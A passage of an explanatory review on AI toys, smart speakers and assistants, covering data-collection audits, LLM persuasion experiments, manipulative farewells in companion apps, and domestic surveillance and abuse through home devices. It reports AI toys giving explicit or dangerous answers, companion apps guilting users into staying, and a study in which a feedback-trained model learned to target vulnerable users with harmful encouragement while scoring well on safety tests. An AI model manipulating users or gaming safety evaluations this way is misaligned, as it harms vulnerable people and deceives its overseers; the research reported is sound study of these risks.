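Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) rates the whole category an "unacceptable" risk after tests of Miko 3 and two other toys. Its objections include design features that create emotional attachment and, in some toys, constant listening.

PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. Two of them, a panda and a rabbit, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Their safety filters became less reliable the longer a conversation lasted, so a toy could easily pass a five-minute check and fail after an hour. In early December, Amazon began removing many AI toys from its store and introduced stricter checks for new ones, according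 to Ulanoff's *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (2026).

These product tests used a handful of toys and adult testers. They show that some toys on sale have behaved this way, which is enough to justify a warning, but they don't measure how often it happens or how children respond.

### Assistants built on large language models

Both voice-assistant audits predate Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, the versions built on large language models, and comparable outside audits of these newer assistants are hard to find. Alexa+ is already on every Fire TV device in the United States. Fire TV users choose its top result 40 per cent more often than they chose the older assistant's (Rijo, 2026, *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*). The suggestions may simply be better, but whoever chooses the top result now has more influence over what people watch.

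The closest recent audit, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), examined nine chatbot services on the web and on phones. It found that several passed conversation titles, users' prompts or screenshots to third parties, often with an identifier that could link them to a person. Even a title written by the chatbot, such as "Coping after a divorce", can be revealing. The finding doesn't apply to speakers, which have different software and fewer outside trackers.

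A passing remark to Alexa can now affect what Amazon offers someone. In its own documents, Amazon gives the example of a customer who mentions to an Echo Show that her sourdough starter needs feeding every 12 hours, after which Alexa can suggest flour. In a 2024 audit, general talk left no trace in Alexa's advertising labels. That result may be out of date, but the two accounts could both be true because shopping suggestions and advertising labels may come from separate systems.

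Amazon has announced About You, a page where customers can see and edit some of what the company has recorded or guessed about them. In *Amazon has an uncomfortably personal profile on you*, Arntz (2026), who writes for a security software company, reports that one shopper found the entry "has flat buttocks", possibly because she had bought a particular kind of leggings. Arntz found no way to turn the page off, but customers can at least see guesses like this one and delete them one by one.

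*Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot show advertisements in chats, and that Meta uses conversations with its assistant to target advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Gemini app had no advertisements in early December 2026, though Google was hiring someone to introduce them.

### Patents, a discontinued product and company policies

A patent granted to Amazon in 2018 describes an assistant that detects from the voice whether a speaker is ill or upset and chooses content to suit, for instance by offering cough drops to someone with a cold. Companies patent many things they never build, so the patent shows only that Amazon thought the idea worth protecting. Iqbal and colleagues write that Amazon had patented the use of voice recordings for targeted advertising but was not directly using them that way. Their experiments didn't test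 this, since they examined the requests and not the sound of the voice.

Amazon's Halo wristband is stronger evidence. Launched in 2020, it had an optional feature called Tone, which analysed the wearer's voice and reported how positive and energetic it sounded. Amazon ended support for Halo in 2023. Tone shows that Amazon could turn voice analysis into a consumer product, but not that the estimates were accurate or that Amazon ever moved the technology into Alexa. Tone is also very different from a speaker that doesn't disclose its estimates, because wearers chose to turn it on and could see the results.

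Privacy policies usually set out in broad terms what a company allows itself to do. Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* counts "sensory data" from devices among a customer's Alexa interactions, a phrase broad enough to cover most of what an Echo can detect. Amazon's *Additional State-Specific Privacy Disclosures* gives purchase preferences as its example of inferred data. App-store declarations are similarly broad. 김 (2026) reports in *스마트홈 앱, 집 주소·위치정보까지 수집…구글·아마존 개인정보 수집 논란* that the security company Surfshark counted 28 of 35 possible data types in the listing for the Alexa app and 22 in Google Home's. The count covers the types of data that the companies say their apps may collect, and doesn't measure how much any app sends.

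Amazon has been more specific in Europe, where it must publish an audited description of how it profiles consumers. In the March 2026 version, Amazon (2026) states that, to personalise its store, it infers only which new types of product or service a customer might like. It keeps these profiles for up to 13 months and judges the overall risk to be low. In the public version, Amazon redacts the number of customers who have opted out. It also writes that it "does not monitor nor collect metrics about the quantitative impact" of this profiling. If so, its staff would have no figures on whether personalised offers were most effective on the evenings when customers felt worst.

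Amazon's *Non-Confidential Summary of the Profiling Report* (2026) contains little about smart speakers. It lists annexes for the store and for Amazon's advertising business, but none for Alexa.

### Beyond an auditor's reach

Research is some way ahead of known practice. In laboratory tests, software recognises emotion in natural speech unreliably, but far better than chance. In products on the market, auditors have documented guesses about users' marital status, housing and shopping interests, as well as network traffic from televisions that recognise programmes. Of these examples, only Halo Tone is known to have estimated something close to mood, and none of the evidence here shows a home assistant timing an offer by how a customer feels.

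That gap may partly reflect what auditors can see. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they depend on the labels companies disclose. If a model responded to a flat voice without producing a named label, nothing readable would appear in the customer's file, and the router would record only encrypted data going to the usual address. Companies could also exchange data directly between their servers, out of outside researchers' view.

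An audit could work without the missing label by looking only at what the assistant does. Researchers could play the same requests to matched accounts, in a cheerful voice for some and a weary voice for others, and compare the offers each group received. They would need many accounts to detect a small difference, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues say the main challenge of their experiments was creating accounts, each with its own phone number. A company could also change the assistant before the researchers finished.

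## Experiments on whether knowing a person's state makes persuasion stronger

Audits use invented customers, so they can't show whether an offer timed to someone's mood would sell more. To find out, researchers have to try to persuade real people, with and without using information about them, and compare the results.

### Why a poor guess can still be useful

A seller can profit from a guess that is usually wrong. Suppose the 80 per cent accurate detector that flagged Anna's evenings is used on 1,000 customers, 50 of whom are in a vulnerable state. It would flag 230 customers, of whom only 40, or 17 per cent, are vulnerable, so the flag would be a poor diagnosis. But only 5 per cent of all the customers are vulnerable, so a seller who contacts only flagged customers reaches a vulnerable person about 3.5 times as often as one who picks names at random.

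Sales increase only if vulnerable people are easier to sell to. The response rates in the table are all invented. They are based on 2 per cent of ordinary customers accepting an offer, and they vary in how much more likely a vulnerable customer is to accept it.

| Vulnerable customers' likelihood of accepting, compared with others' | Sales per 1,000 offers at random | Sales per 1,000 offers to flagged customers | Gain |
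|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| Twice | 21 | 23 | 12% |
| 5 times | 24 | 34 | 41% |
| 20 times | 39 | 86 | 121% |

The same detector can be worthless or can more than double sales. Detection studies measure its accuracy, but only persuasion experiments can supply the figures in the left-hand column, which depend on how people behave under pressure.

If offers cost nothing to send, the seller may as well send them to all 1,000 customers and reach all 50 vulnerable ones. Targeting helps the seller when each contact costs money, or when the offer would annoy or alarm everyone else. For example, an advertisement that plays on despair to sell an expensive loan would bring complaints if a whole town saw it.

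A company can use a guess about a person's state to choose what to say, when to say it or whom to approach. If a travel firm thinks Anna's father is lonely, it can describe a cruise as a way to meet people, send the offer at three in the morning, or ring him instead of his sociable neighbour. Most experiments have tested only the choice of words.

### Advertisements matched to personality

For *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone advertisements. In one pair, one advertisement was for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and the other was for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants rated which of the two was more effective, then filled in a personality questionnaire.

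In the first experiment, with 120 people, someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned towards the advertisement aimed at extraverts by 0.40 standard deviations. In a repeat with 471 people, the figure was 0.29. The effect of openness fell from 0.36 to 0.16, and the effect of conscientiousness fell from 0.29 to 0.20. Agreeableness made no significant difference in either experiment. Small first experiments often overestimate an effect, so the lower figures are probably more accurate.

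Some participants in the repeat experiment learned beforehand that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities. This did not detectably weaken the effect. One test of manipulation is whether an offer still works when people know the reason for it, and these advertisements did quite well on that test.

The design may overstate how well tailoring works in practice. Each advertisement competed with one written for the opposite kind of person, whereas a real advertiser would choose between a tailored advertisement and a good general one. Preferring one iPhone advertisement to another also doesn't mean that someone will buy an iPhone. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* has a similar limit. In two experiments with 440 and 804 people, participants rated real political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness, but a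 rating doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed. Matz and colleagues used other measures later in their series, and Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, summarise the results as including effects on what people were willing to pay or donate.

The questionnaire used by Matz and colleagues also measured personality much better than a home device is likely to. If a system's estimate of extraversion correlates with the questionnaire at 0.37, as the average estimate did for the system trained on job interviews, the effect of 0.29 would shrink to about 0.29 × 0.37, or 0.11, which is roughly 1 per cent of the variation in people's preferences. The effect would be close to zero if the correlation were 0.05, the highest that any model reached on "is reserved" from ordinary conversation.

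The team did not tailor any iPhone advertisements to neuroticism, the trait closest to vulnerability, because it expected a message for calm people to appeal to anxious people too.

### Political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured changes of opinion in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

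The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They put each participant's starting opinion, and the reason given for it, into the model's instructions. They trained models on earlier conversations paired with this information and nine further facts, such as age and political party. They also had a second model use all of this to pick the most promising reply. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average across the three methods, and no method added more than 1 point.

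| Change to the conversation | Extra movement in opinion, points |
|---|---|
| Personalising it | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Sending the reply, out of 12 or more, that a second model predicts will persuade best (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation with GPT-4o instead of showing a message it wrote | 2.94 |
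| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

When told to rely on facts, the models moved opinions by 10.6 points in total, about 25 times the effect of personalisation. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.30 points of movement, so personalisation added about as much as one or two more claims. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people, and methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

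This is good evidence that knowing a few facts about a voter does little to make a political argument more persuasive. It is weaker evidence about the effect of knowing someone's mood, because the models had information about participants' opinions and backgrounds but not about whether they were tired, lonely or upset.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported a more striking result in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Their 900 participants each debated a topic such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. The same information did not make human opponents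 detectably more persuasive.

That comparison changes both the debater and the information. Isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original paper reported a significant difference (p = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error and gave a corrected p-value of 0.07. GPT-4's odds were 49 per cent higher with the information, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 per cent lower to 128 per cent higher, so the data are compatible with both no benefit and a very large one.

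It is also unclear what GPT-4 did with the information. Its arguments were similar on the team's standard language measures, such as analytical tone and pronoun use, whether or not it had the information.

### Everyday decisions

People might be easier to sway on the practical matters they ask assistants about, because they often have no firm view on them. Two experiments from 2026 tested this with the same model, GPT-5.4, and got nearly opposite results.

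In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in Britain decided whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant then argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments for everyone. For half the participants, it said it would explain things "based on your background in" their field of work, study or hobby, and drew its analogies from that field. It was also warm toward half the participants, using praise and emojis.

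The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both lowered confidence about as much as the plain one. People's decisions hardly differed between versions. With each one, 54 to 60 per cent of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and an analogy from nursing gives a nurse no information about floods. When the team controlled for length and readability, neither tailoring nor warmth had a significant effect by itself. The clumsy announcement may also have hurt, because it made the attempt at tailoring obvious.

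Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, studied a decision to which personal circumstances are somewhat relevant. They asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three real but anonymized drug companies as long-term investments. There was no correct order. Participants talked to an assistant that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned to it in rotation, then ranked the companies again.

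For half the participants, the assistant tied its arguments to their values and to facts such as their age, job, income and household. It used the same evidence as it did with the other participants and still recommended its assigned ranking. With this tailoring, 59.2 per cent of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent without it, and the odds of moving further towards the assistant's ranking about doubled. Matching the assistant's manner to participants' personalities had no significant effect after the team corrected for the number of tests.

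Participants who got the tailored arguments rated the assistant's influence on them higher, at 5.2 on a seven-point scale against 4.5, but did not rate the assistant as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. A company that tracked only customer satisfaction would not have detected that its assistant was steering people more strongly. Knowing that you are being influenced also seems to be a weak defence against it.

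Tailoring rearranged people's lists, but it did not make them say they were more likely to invest in the assistant's choice than the untailored version did. Participants rated their likelihood of investing in each company from 0 to 100, and the assistant shifted these ratings towards its favourite by about 27 points with or without tailoring. Nobody had money at stake, but real stakes are not far off. Rahman and colleagues note that in June 2026 ChatGPT introduced a feature that lets users connect their financial accounts and store "financial memories".

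### Why the trials disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Matz and colleagues compared a message that suited the reader with one meant for the opposite sort of person, so the poor fit of one could explain the gap as easily as the good fit of the other. Hackenburg and colleagues compared tailored arguments with untailored ones from a model that was already persuasive, which are much harder to beat. The result also depended on the comparison in another team's political experiments, which Yazan and colleagues describe. In three experiments without an untailored group, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. When the team added such a group in a fourth, personalisation's advantage was not significant.

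The kind of information probably matters as well. In an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, messages tailored to demographic attributes had no advantage. According to Yazan and colleagues, Teeny and Matz responded that tailoring to people's age or opinions shouldn't work if people don't consider these very important, and that personality or moral values would be a better basis. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) largely agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested only one model with one way of prompting it, and wrote that their result might be a lower bound.

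The two experiments with GPT-5.4 suggest more specifically that personal information helps persuasion when it is relevant to the decision. Age and income can be reasons to prefer one investment to another, but a hobby is no reason to spend less on a flood barrier. If so, knowing about Anna's debts could help an assistant argue for a loan much more effectively, while knowing her taste in music would hardly help. But the experiments also differed in their subject, their participants and how openly the assistant announced the tailoring. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary only the relevance of the information.

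Chance could also explain part of the difference. Experiments with a few hundred people can reliably detect only fairly large effects, and their estimates are imprecise. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to measure an effect of less than half a point, so their estimate is the most trustworthy one here, though it applies only to politics and to the facts their models had.

### Five days with the same assistant

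A household may use the same assistant for years, so an experiment with a ten-minute conversation could miss effects that build up. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations. In another, it had a summary of a long questionnaire the participant had filled in, and in a third, it had no information about the participant.

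Participants felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and rated it more useful and more competent. Personalisation made no detectable difference to these trends. By the end, participants in all three groups were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Because all three groups talked to a chatbot and the topic changed daily, the experiment isn't proof that repeated contact by itself caused these changes.

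After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the advice than the group with the plain chatbot. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them. But on the first day the chatbot with a memory had nothing stored yet, so its instructions to personalise are a likelier cause, as the researchers acknowledge in a note. The gap narrowed over the week for the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire.

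In a separate exercise, participants were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from a personalised chatbot. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions, but the team hadn't planned that comparison.

People also revealed more personal details from day to day, and the number rose faster with the chatbot that had a memory. They did not report opening up more to that chatbot than to the others, so they may not have noticed the difference. This suggests that as Anna becomes familiar with an assistant, she may come to trust it even if it knows nothing about her, and may tell it more as her trust grows.

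### Choosing words by emotion

All the information in these trials came from what participants had written or said about themselves. *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues, 2025) came closer to household sensing, because its robot estimated a person's emotion during the conversation and used that estimate to choose its next line.

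The robot, a small humanoid called NAO, interviewed university students about how they studied and tried to convince them that sleep and moderate amounts of coffee help with exams. Software transcribed each answer, translated it into English and looked for words associated with emotions such as fear or joy. The robot then picked one of eight versions of its next line and changed the colour of its eyes to match. A control group heard neutral lines. The software analysed only the words, so it would have missed any emotion that a student expressed only through tone of voice.

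Matching emotions did not make the robot more persuasive overall. The paper reports a significant increase in agreement with one claim, that moderate caffeine helps performance, but the p-value it gives, 0.158, is not significant by the usual standard. Students found the robot that matched their emotions more empathetic and credited it with more feelings and intentions.

The team recruited 42 students but analysed only 34 conversations. They left out five because of technical faults, and three more because the robot's reading of the student's emotions agreed too little with that of human judges. The remaining conversations were therefore close to a best case for emotion detection. But the experiment leaves the question open, because with 19 students in one group and 15 in the other, it would probably have missed any effect smaller than about one standard deviation, which is very large for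 persuasion.

An assistant might also be able to create a mood that makes a person easier to persuade. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked about a charity with one of eight chatbots, which differed in attitude, authority and style of reasoning. People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse, cared less about the cause and trusted the chatbot less, yet they tended to donate more. The chatbots' personalities as a whole did not affect decisions, so this is only weak evidence. If the effect holds up, accurate mood detection matters less, because a chatbot could lower people's mood before asking for money.

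### Messages at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more the longer people stay. Users often say goodbye before they leave, so an app can detect when they are about to go. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how the apps respond to these goodbyes and whether those responses keep users in the conversation.

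They first tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side for four exchanges, and then the team sent a goodbye. (The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real.) Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. There were none from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation.

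Next, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion that the team had built, then said goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges on a fictional app and rated how strongly they intended to stop using it, from 0 to 100. The table shows the results alongside each tactic's share of the apps' manipulative replies.

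| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Average extra stay, seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
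| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite farewell did. The promise of one more thing worked best, because it made people curious. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. About three-quarters of those who wrote back after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed out of politeness, including one who assured the companion that it had been "more than enough".

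The paper's main finding is that such replies raise engagement by up to 14 times. The absolute effect is more modest, because people who got a polite farewell wrote almost nothing more. The most effective reply added about 82 seconds. Over millions of conversations, though, that extra time is worth a good deal to a company that sells advertising.

The risk to the company depended on the tactic. Needy and coercive replies made people much more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it to others. The promise of one more thing did not significantly raise any of the measured risks, so a company that dropped the tactics that annoyed its customers would still keep the one that kept them on the app longest. These results reflect only what people said they would do after reading a single exchange, and people who met the same tactic every night might well tire of it.

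The most common reply in the apps was far from the most effective, so counting how often a system uses manipulative tactics doesn't measure how much those tactics change what people do. Google DeepMind also drew this distinction in its manipulation study of 10,101 people.

In another experiment, with 1,160 adults, the companion's promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. The companion didn't need to know people well or detect their mood. A home speaker could make the same promise when Anna says good night.

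De Freitas and colleagues compared different replies at the same moment, so they did not measure how much good timing helps. To learn whether people are easier to influence at certain moments, researchers would have to send the same message at different moments.

### Finding the people who give way

In the experiment on investments, people who called themselves beginners or intermediates seemed easier to persuade. After talking to the assistant, 52.0 per cent of them changed their ranking, compared with 38.6 per cent of more experienced people. That difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, though the less experienced group reported feeling clearly more influenced. Rahman and colleagues found no reliable evidence that tailored arguments worked especially well on this group. If both results hold, a company could gain from knowing who is inexperienced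 even without tailoring what its assistant tells them.

Developers might not have to look for such people deliberately, because a model can learn to find them during training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* with Llama-3-8B, a small model that is now old. They repeatedly retrained it based on whether simulated users, played by other language models, approved of its replies.

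In one set of conversations, the model acted as a therapist to simulated users who described a temptation, such as taking drugs. Some of these users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and they approved when it encouraged them to give in. The others could make their own decisions and did not reward such encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible or dependent, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them to do harmful things, although nobody had told it to look for vulnerable people. It gave everyone else appropriate advice.

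The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The researchers tried mixing safety examples into the training and having another model filter out harmful conversations. Both helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation or scored better on safety tests while still behaving badly.

All the victims were simulated, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real people can be manipulated. The clues were also much clearer than anything a motion sensor provides, because the team had asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write each background so that it implied either gullibility or independence.

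With poorer clues, whether training favours manipulation depends on how much reward the system loses by guessing wrong. The detector in the sales example flags 190 ordinary customers along with the 40 vulnerable ones, or 4.75 ordinary customers for each vulnerable one. If ordinary customers dislike a manipulative reply and say so, training will favour it only when each vulnerable customer adds more than 4.75 times as much reward as each ordinary customer takes away. A disapproval button therefore gives everyone some protection. But a system that learns only from sales loses nothing when a customer ignores an offer, so it could learn to manipulate even with a very poor detector.

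### What remains untested in homes

None of these trials used home sensor data. In most of them, the model received people's answers to questionnaires about themselves, which were far more accurate than guesses from movement, sleep or tone of voice would be. Errors in such guesses would usually reduce any persuasive benefit of the information. But a device in someone's bedroom could detect exhaustion or grief as it happens, which a questionnaire about age and politics doesn't record. These experiments can't show whether the errors or the immediate detection would matter more.

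These experiments also provide no data for the left-hand column of the sales table, because no participant received the same offer on both a bad evening and an ordinary one. They therefore don't measure whether Anna would be easier to persuade when she is sad, or by how much. People may be easier to persuade when they are sad, or they may just want to be left alone.

Researchers could try this without hurting anyone by using harmless suggestions, such as going for a walk. They would send some when a sensor indicated low mood and others at random times, then compare how many people followed each kind. The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 2 per cent of people follow a suggestion on an ordinary evening and 10 per cent on a bad one, and that the detector is the one from the sales example. About 3.4 per cent would then follow the suggestions timed by the sensor and 2.4 per cent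 the random ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, a team would need about 4,500 suggestions of each kind, and more if the same people received several. Twenty homes over 30 days, as in the Korean study, would yield only 600 in total at one a day, while a company with a million speakers could collect enough in an evening.

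## Interviews, surveys and case reports on control within the household

A company might need thousands of trials to learn whether Anna is easier to persuade on a bad evening. Tom, who lives with her, probably already knows. He can also do things a company can't, such as locking her out. Researchers study such coercion by interviewing victims, surveying the people who help them and reading court records. These studies describe in detail how people control one another through home devices, but they can't establish how common such control is, because most researchers recruit people who have already encountered it.

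### What the account holder can do

Whoever installs a device usually holds the main account. *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research which found that the installer has the most control and may deliberately restrict what other residents can do. Tom, who can already read Anna's questions in the log, can also add or remove her as a user. If he has a camera in the kitchen, he can get an alert when the front door opens and look in from his office. Each of these features has an ordinary use, so he has an innocent explanation for all of them. Verbraucherzentrale Sachsen, a German consumer advice centre, suggests that people who live together discuss which functions they want, since a smart home changes what they know about each other.

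Two cameras produce 336 hours of video a week, so even a very jealous man would skip most of it. An AI summary could reduce the week to a page and add judgements that the video doesn't contain, such as "seemed agitated after the phone call". If a judgement is wrong, Anna has to dispute an account of her own day that she may never have seen. *Chapter One*, a self-published and unverified story by a survivor, jessmaeve, describes how everyday AI tools and transcripts "hardened suspicion into a script of control".

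### Partners and former partners

*Same violence, different answer* (2026) describes coercive control as a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting that erodes a person's freedom to act. If a man checks the door log every evening, his partner may stop going out without ever being threatened.

Stephenson and colleagues interviewed three victims and 17 advocates who support victims in the United States. They heard about 39 instances of abuse involving cameras, trackers, thermostats, lights and other devices. An instance was one combination of victim, device and type of abuse, so one person could account for several. Some abusers used the devices to spy and others to harass. The team also cites earlier interviews that described abusers using devices to make victims doubt their own perceptions. If the heating goes off on a winter night and the person with the app denies touching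 it, the other resident has little evidence to show the police.

The team identified 21 barriers that victims face. Devices rarely indicate that someone is misusing them, and victims struggle to remove a partner's access if that partner set up the devices. Stopping the abuse is close to impossible for victims who still live with the abuser. In a companion study, *Abuse Vectors* (2023), most of the same researchers sorted online accounts of abuse into four patterns. One was covert spying with hidden cameras, recorders and trackers, which requires no access to the victim's own devices.

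In a recent American case, a man allegedly monitored his former wife by means that didn't depend on inferring her state of mind, including an ordinary Alexa function. On 9 November 2026, a Washington appeals court upheld a five-year protection order against the man, who had pleaded guilty to assaulting her, according to Tech Times UK's *Ex-Husband Allegedly Used Amazon Alexa to Spy on Former Wife* (2026). He had moved out. Two months after a court forbade him to contact her, he allegedly used Drop In, which opens a live connection to a linked Alexa device, to connect to the one in her home. The judgment doesn't establish what he heard or how he still had access. He also allegedly changed her email password, and reportedly knew when she was out of town because he was tracking her credit card purchases.

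Shelter staff in Germany report similarly simple methods. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) describes a survey of 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling services, who estimated that about half of the women who had come to them in the previous four weeks had experienced abuse involving technology. For every 100 consultations about such abuse, they mentioned abusers signing in to women's accounts or using their phones 91.2 times, Bluetooth trackers 6.3 times and secretly installed monitoring apps 2.8 times. The most common single method, with 24.3 mentions per 100 consultations, was linking the woman's messaging app to the abuser's computer. An abuser may need her unlocked phone only once to do this, and can then read her chats for some time.

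These are staff estimates, and professionals interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. The survey's organisers think the figures are more likely to be too low than too high, because staff may not recognise the technology and women may be ashamed to mention it. The women had already sought help, so the survey can't measure how common such abuse is among women in general. *Digitale (Ex-)Partnerschaftsgewalt* (2026), a report by the German women's shelter network Frauenhauskoordinierung, also finds that abusers increasingly use social media, location trackers and cloud accounts.

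Someone can also threaten to reveal information from a device. *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (2025) lists blackmail with such information among the crimes that smart devices make easier, along with stalking and partner abuse. A recording of what the victim said is usually more useful for blackmail than an estimate of how she felt.

Asking for help can be risky too. If Anna asks the kitchen speaker about shelters, Tom may find the question in the log. It is safer for someone who suspects monitoring to look for help on a device the abuser has never handled. The Coalition Against Stalkerware, an international alliance, advises people to make a safety plan before they remove monitoring software, because an abuser who notices the change may become more violent. AI models may also give poor advice. *Same violence, different answer* cites an expert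 review of four models, two of them built for victims of partner violence. Most of the four models' answers about abuse through technology were inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe, and 60 per cent lacked critical safety warnings.

### Domestic workers at work and at home

In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in Britain about AI-driven devices in their employers' homes and their own. A nanny, for example, may work in view of an employer's camera and have control of the one in her own home. The study was open to nannies, babysitters, carers and cleaners who regularly encountered at least one such device in both settings. The interviews lasted 74 minutes on average and concentrated on cameras and smart speakers.

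All the participants worried about cameras at work. One had worked in a house with cameras in her bedroom, and another in a place where a camera covered the bathroom. Some cameras send alerts when they detect movement or a baby's crying, and participants also feared that employers would use these alerts to judge how quickly they responded. One nanny said a camera had turned to face her while she was holding a crying baby, and she felt it was watching "what kind of person I am, not just what I do".

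The study can't show whether the camera did anything of the kind, because He and colleagues relied on the workers' accounts and didn't inspect the devices or interview employers. Crying detection estimates something about the baby, and an employer could use its timestamps against the nanny without any estimate of her character. The nanny was uncomfortable either way, and several participants said they behaved differently because they felt watched.

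The same nanny found a previous worker's name still stored in a smart speaker, and wondered what it would keep about her after she left. A few participants said employers had asked them to check what children said to a speaker. This made them responsible for the children's privacy as well as their care, and they feared being blamed if something went wrong.

Recruitment agencies made it harder for workers to object to monitoring. Participants said that agencies sided with employers, and one worker reported fees of 20 to 30 per cent of the first month's salary. Another had asked for privacy training and learned that it wasn't part of the service. Contracts might mention "CCTV" but not that it detected sounds or how long the employer would keep the footage. Some migrant workers felt unable to refuse a heavily monitored job because they might lose their visa or future placements.

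In the study's clearest case of coercion, an ordinary camera view showed the employer when to intervene, and the coercion came from violence. A live-in nanny described how the employer saw on camera that her colleague was using a phone, slapped the colleague and demanded to check it. When the employer asked for the nanny's phone, she handed it over at once, out of fear.

At home, most participants ran their own devices. They chose where to put a camera, turned off face recognition or cloud backups, and warned visitors with stickers. Several did so because of what they had seen at work. They were also less willing to accept an employer's refusal to use access limits and a delete button, because they knew a device could have these features. But being at home didn't guarantee control. In many households a man held the main account, and one participant's father was the only person who could delete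 or share recordings.

Control of the account probably explains much of the difference between the two settings. Employers' cameras also usually had more advanced AI functions, so the participants may have been reacting partly to those.

Many participants saw advantages in cameras. Footage could show that they had done their work, or what had happened if a child remembered an incident differently. One participant, who worked for a government official with bodyguards and more than 20 cameras, felt "100% secure". Negotiation sometimes worked. One employer moved a camera out of a bedroom on request.

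*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) found a similar imbalance in Jordan, where employers and heads of households decide which devices enter the home. Migrant women who work in these homes depend economically on their employers and have limited legal protection. A regulator told the researchers that oversight is "effectively absent".

### Relatives who watch from a distance

Many families install sensors out of concern for an older relative, who may want them too. In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied daily reports that AI generates from the sensor data. They first showed sample reports to two older people and 12 relatives of older people. All the relatives liked the format and expected it to give them peace of mind. Neither older participant found it intrusive, and one called herself "an open book".

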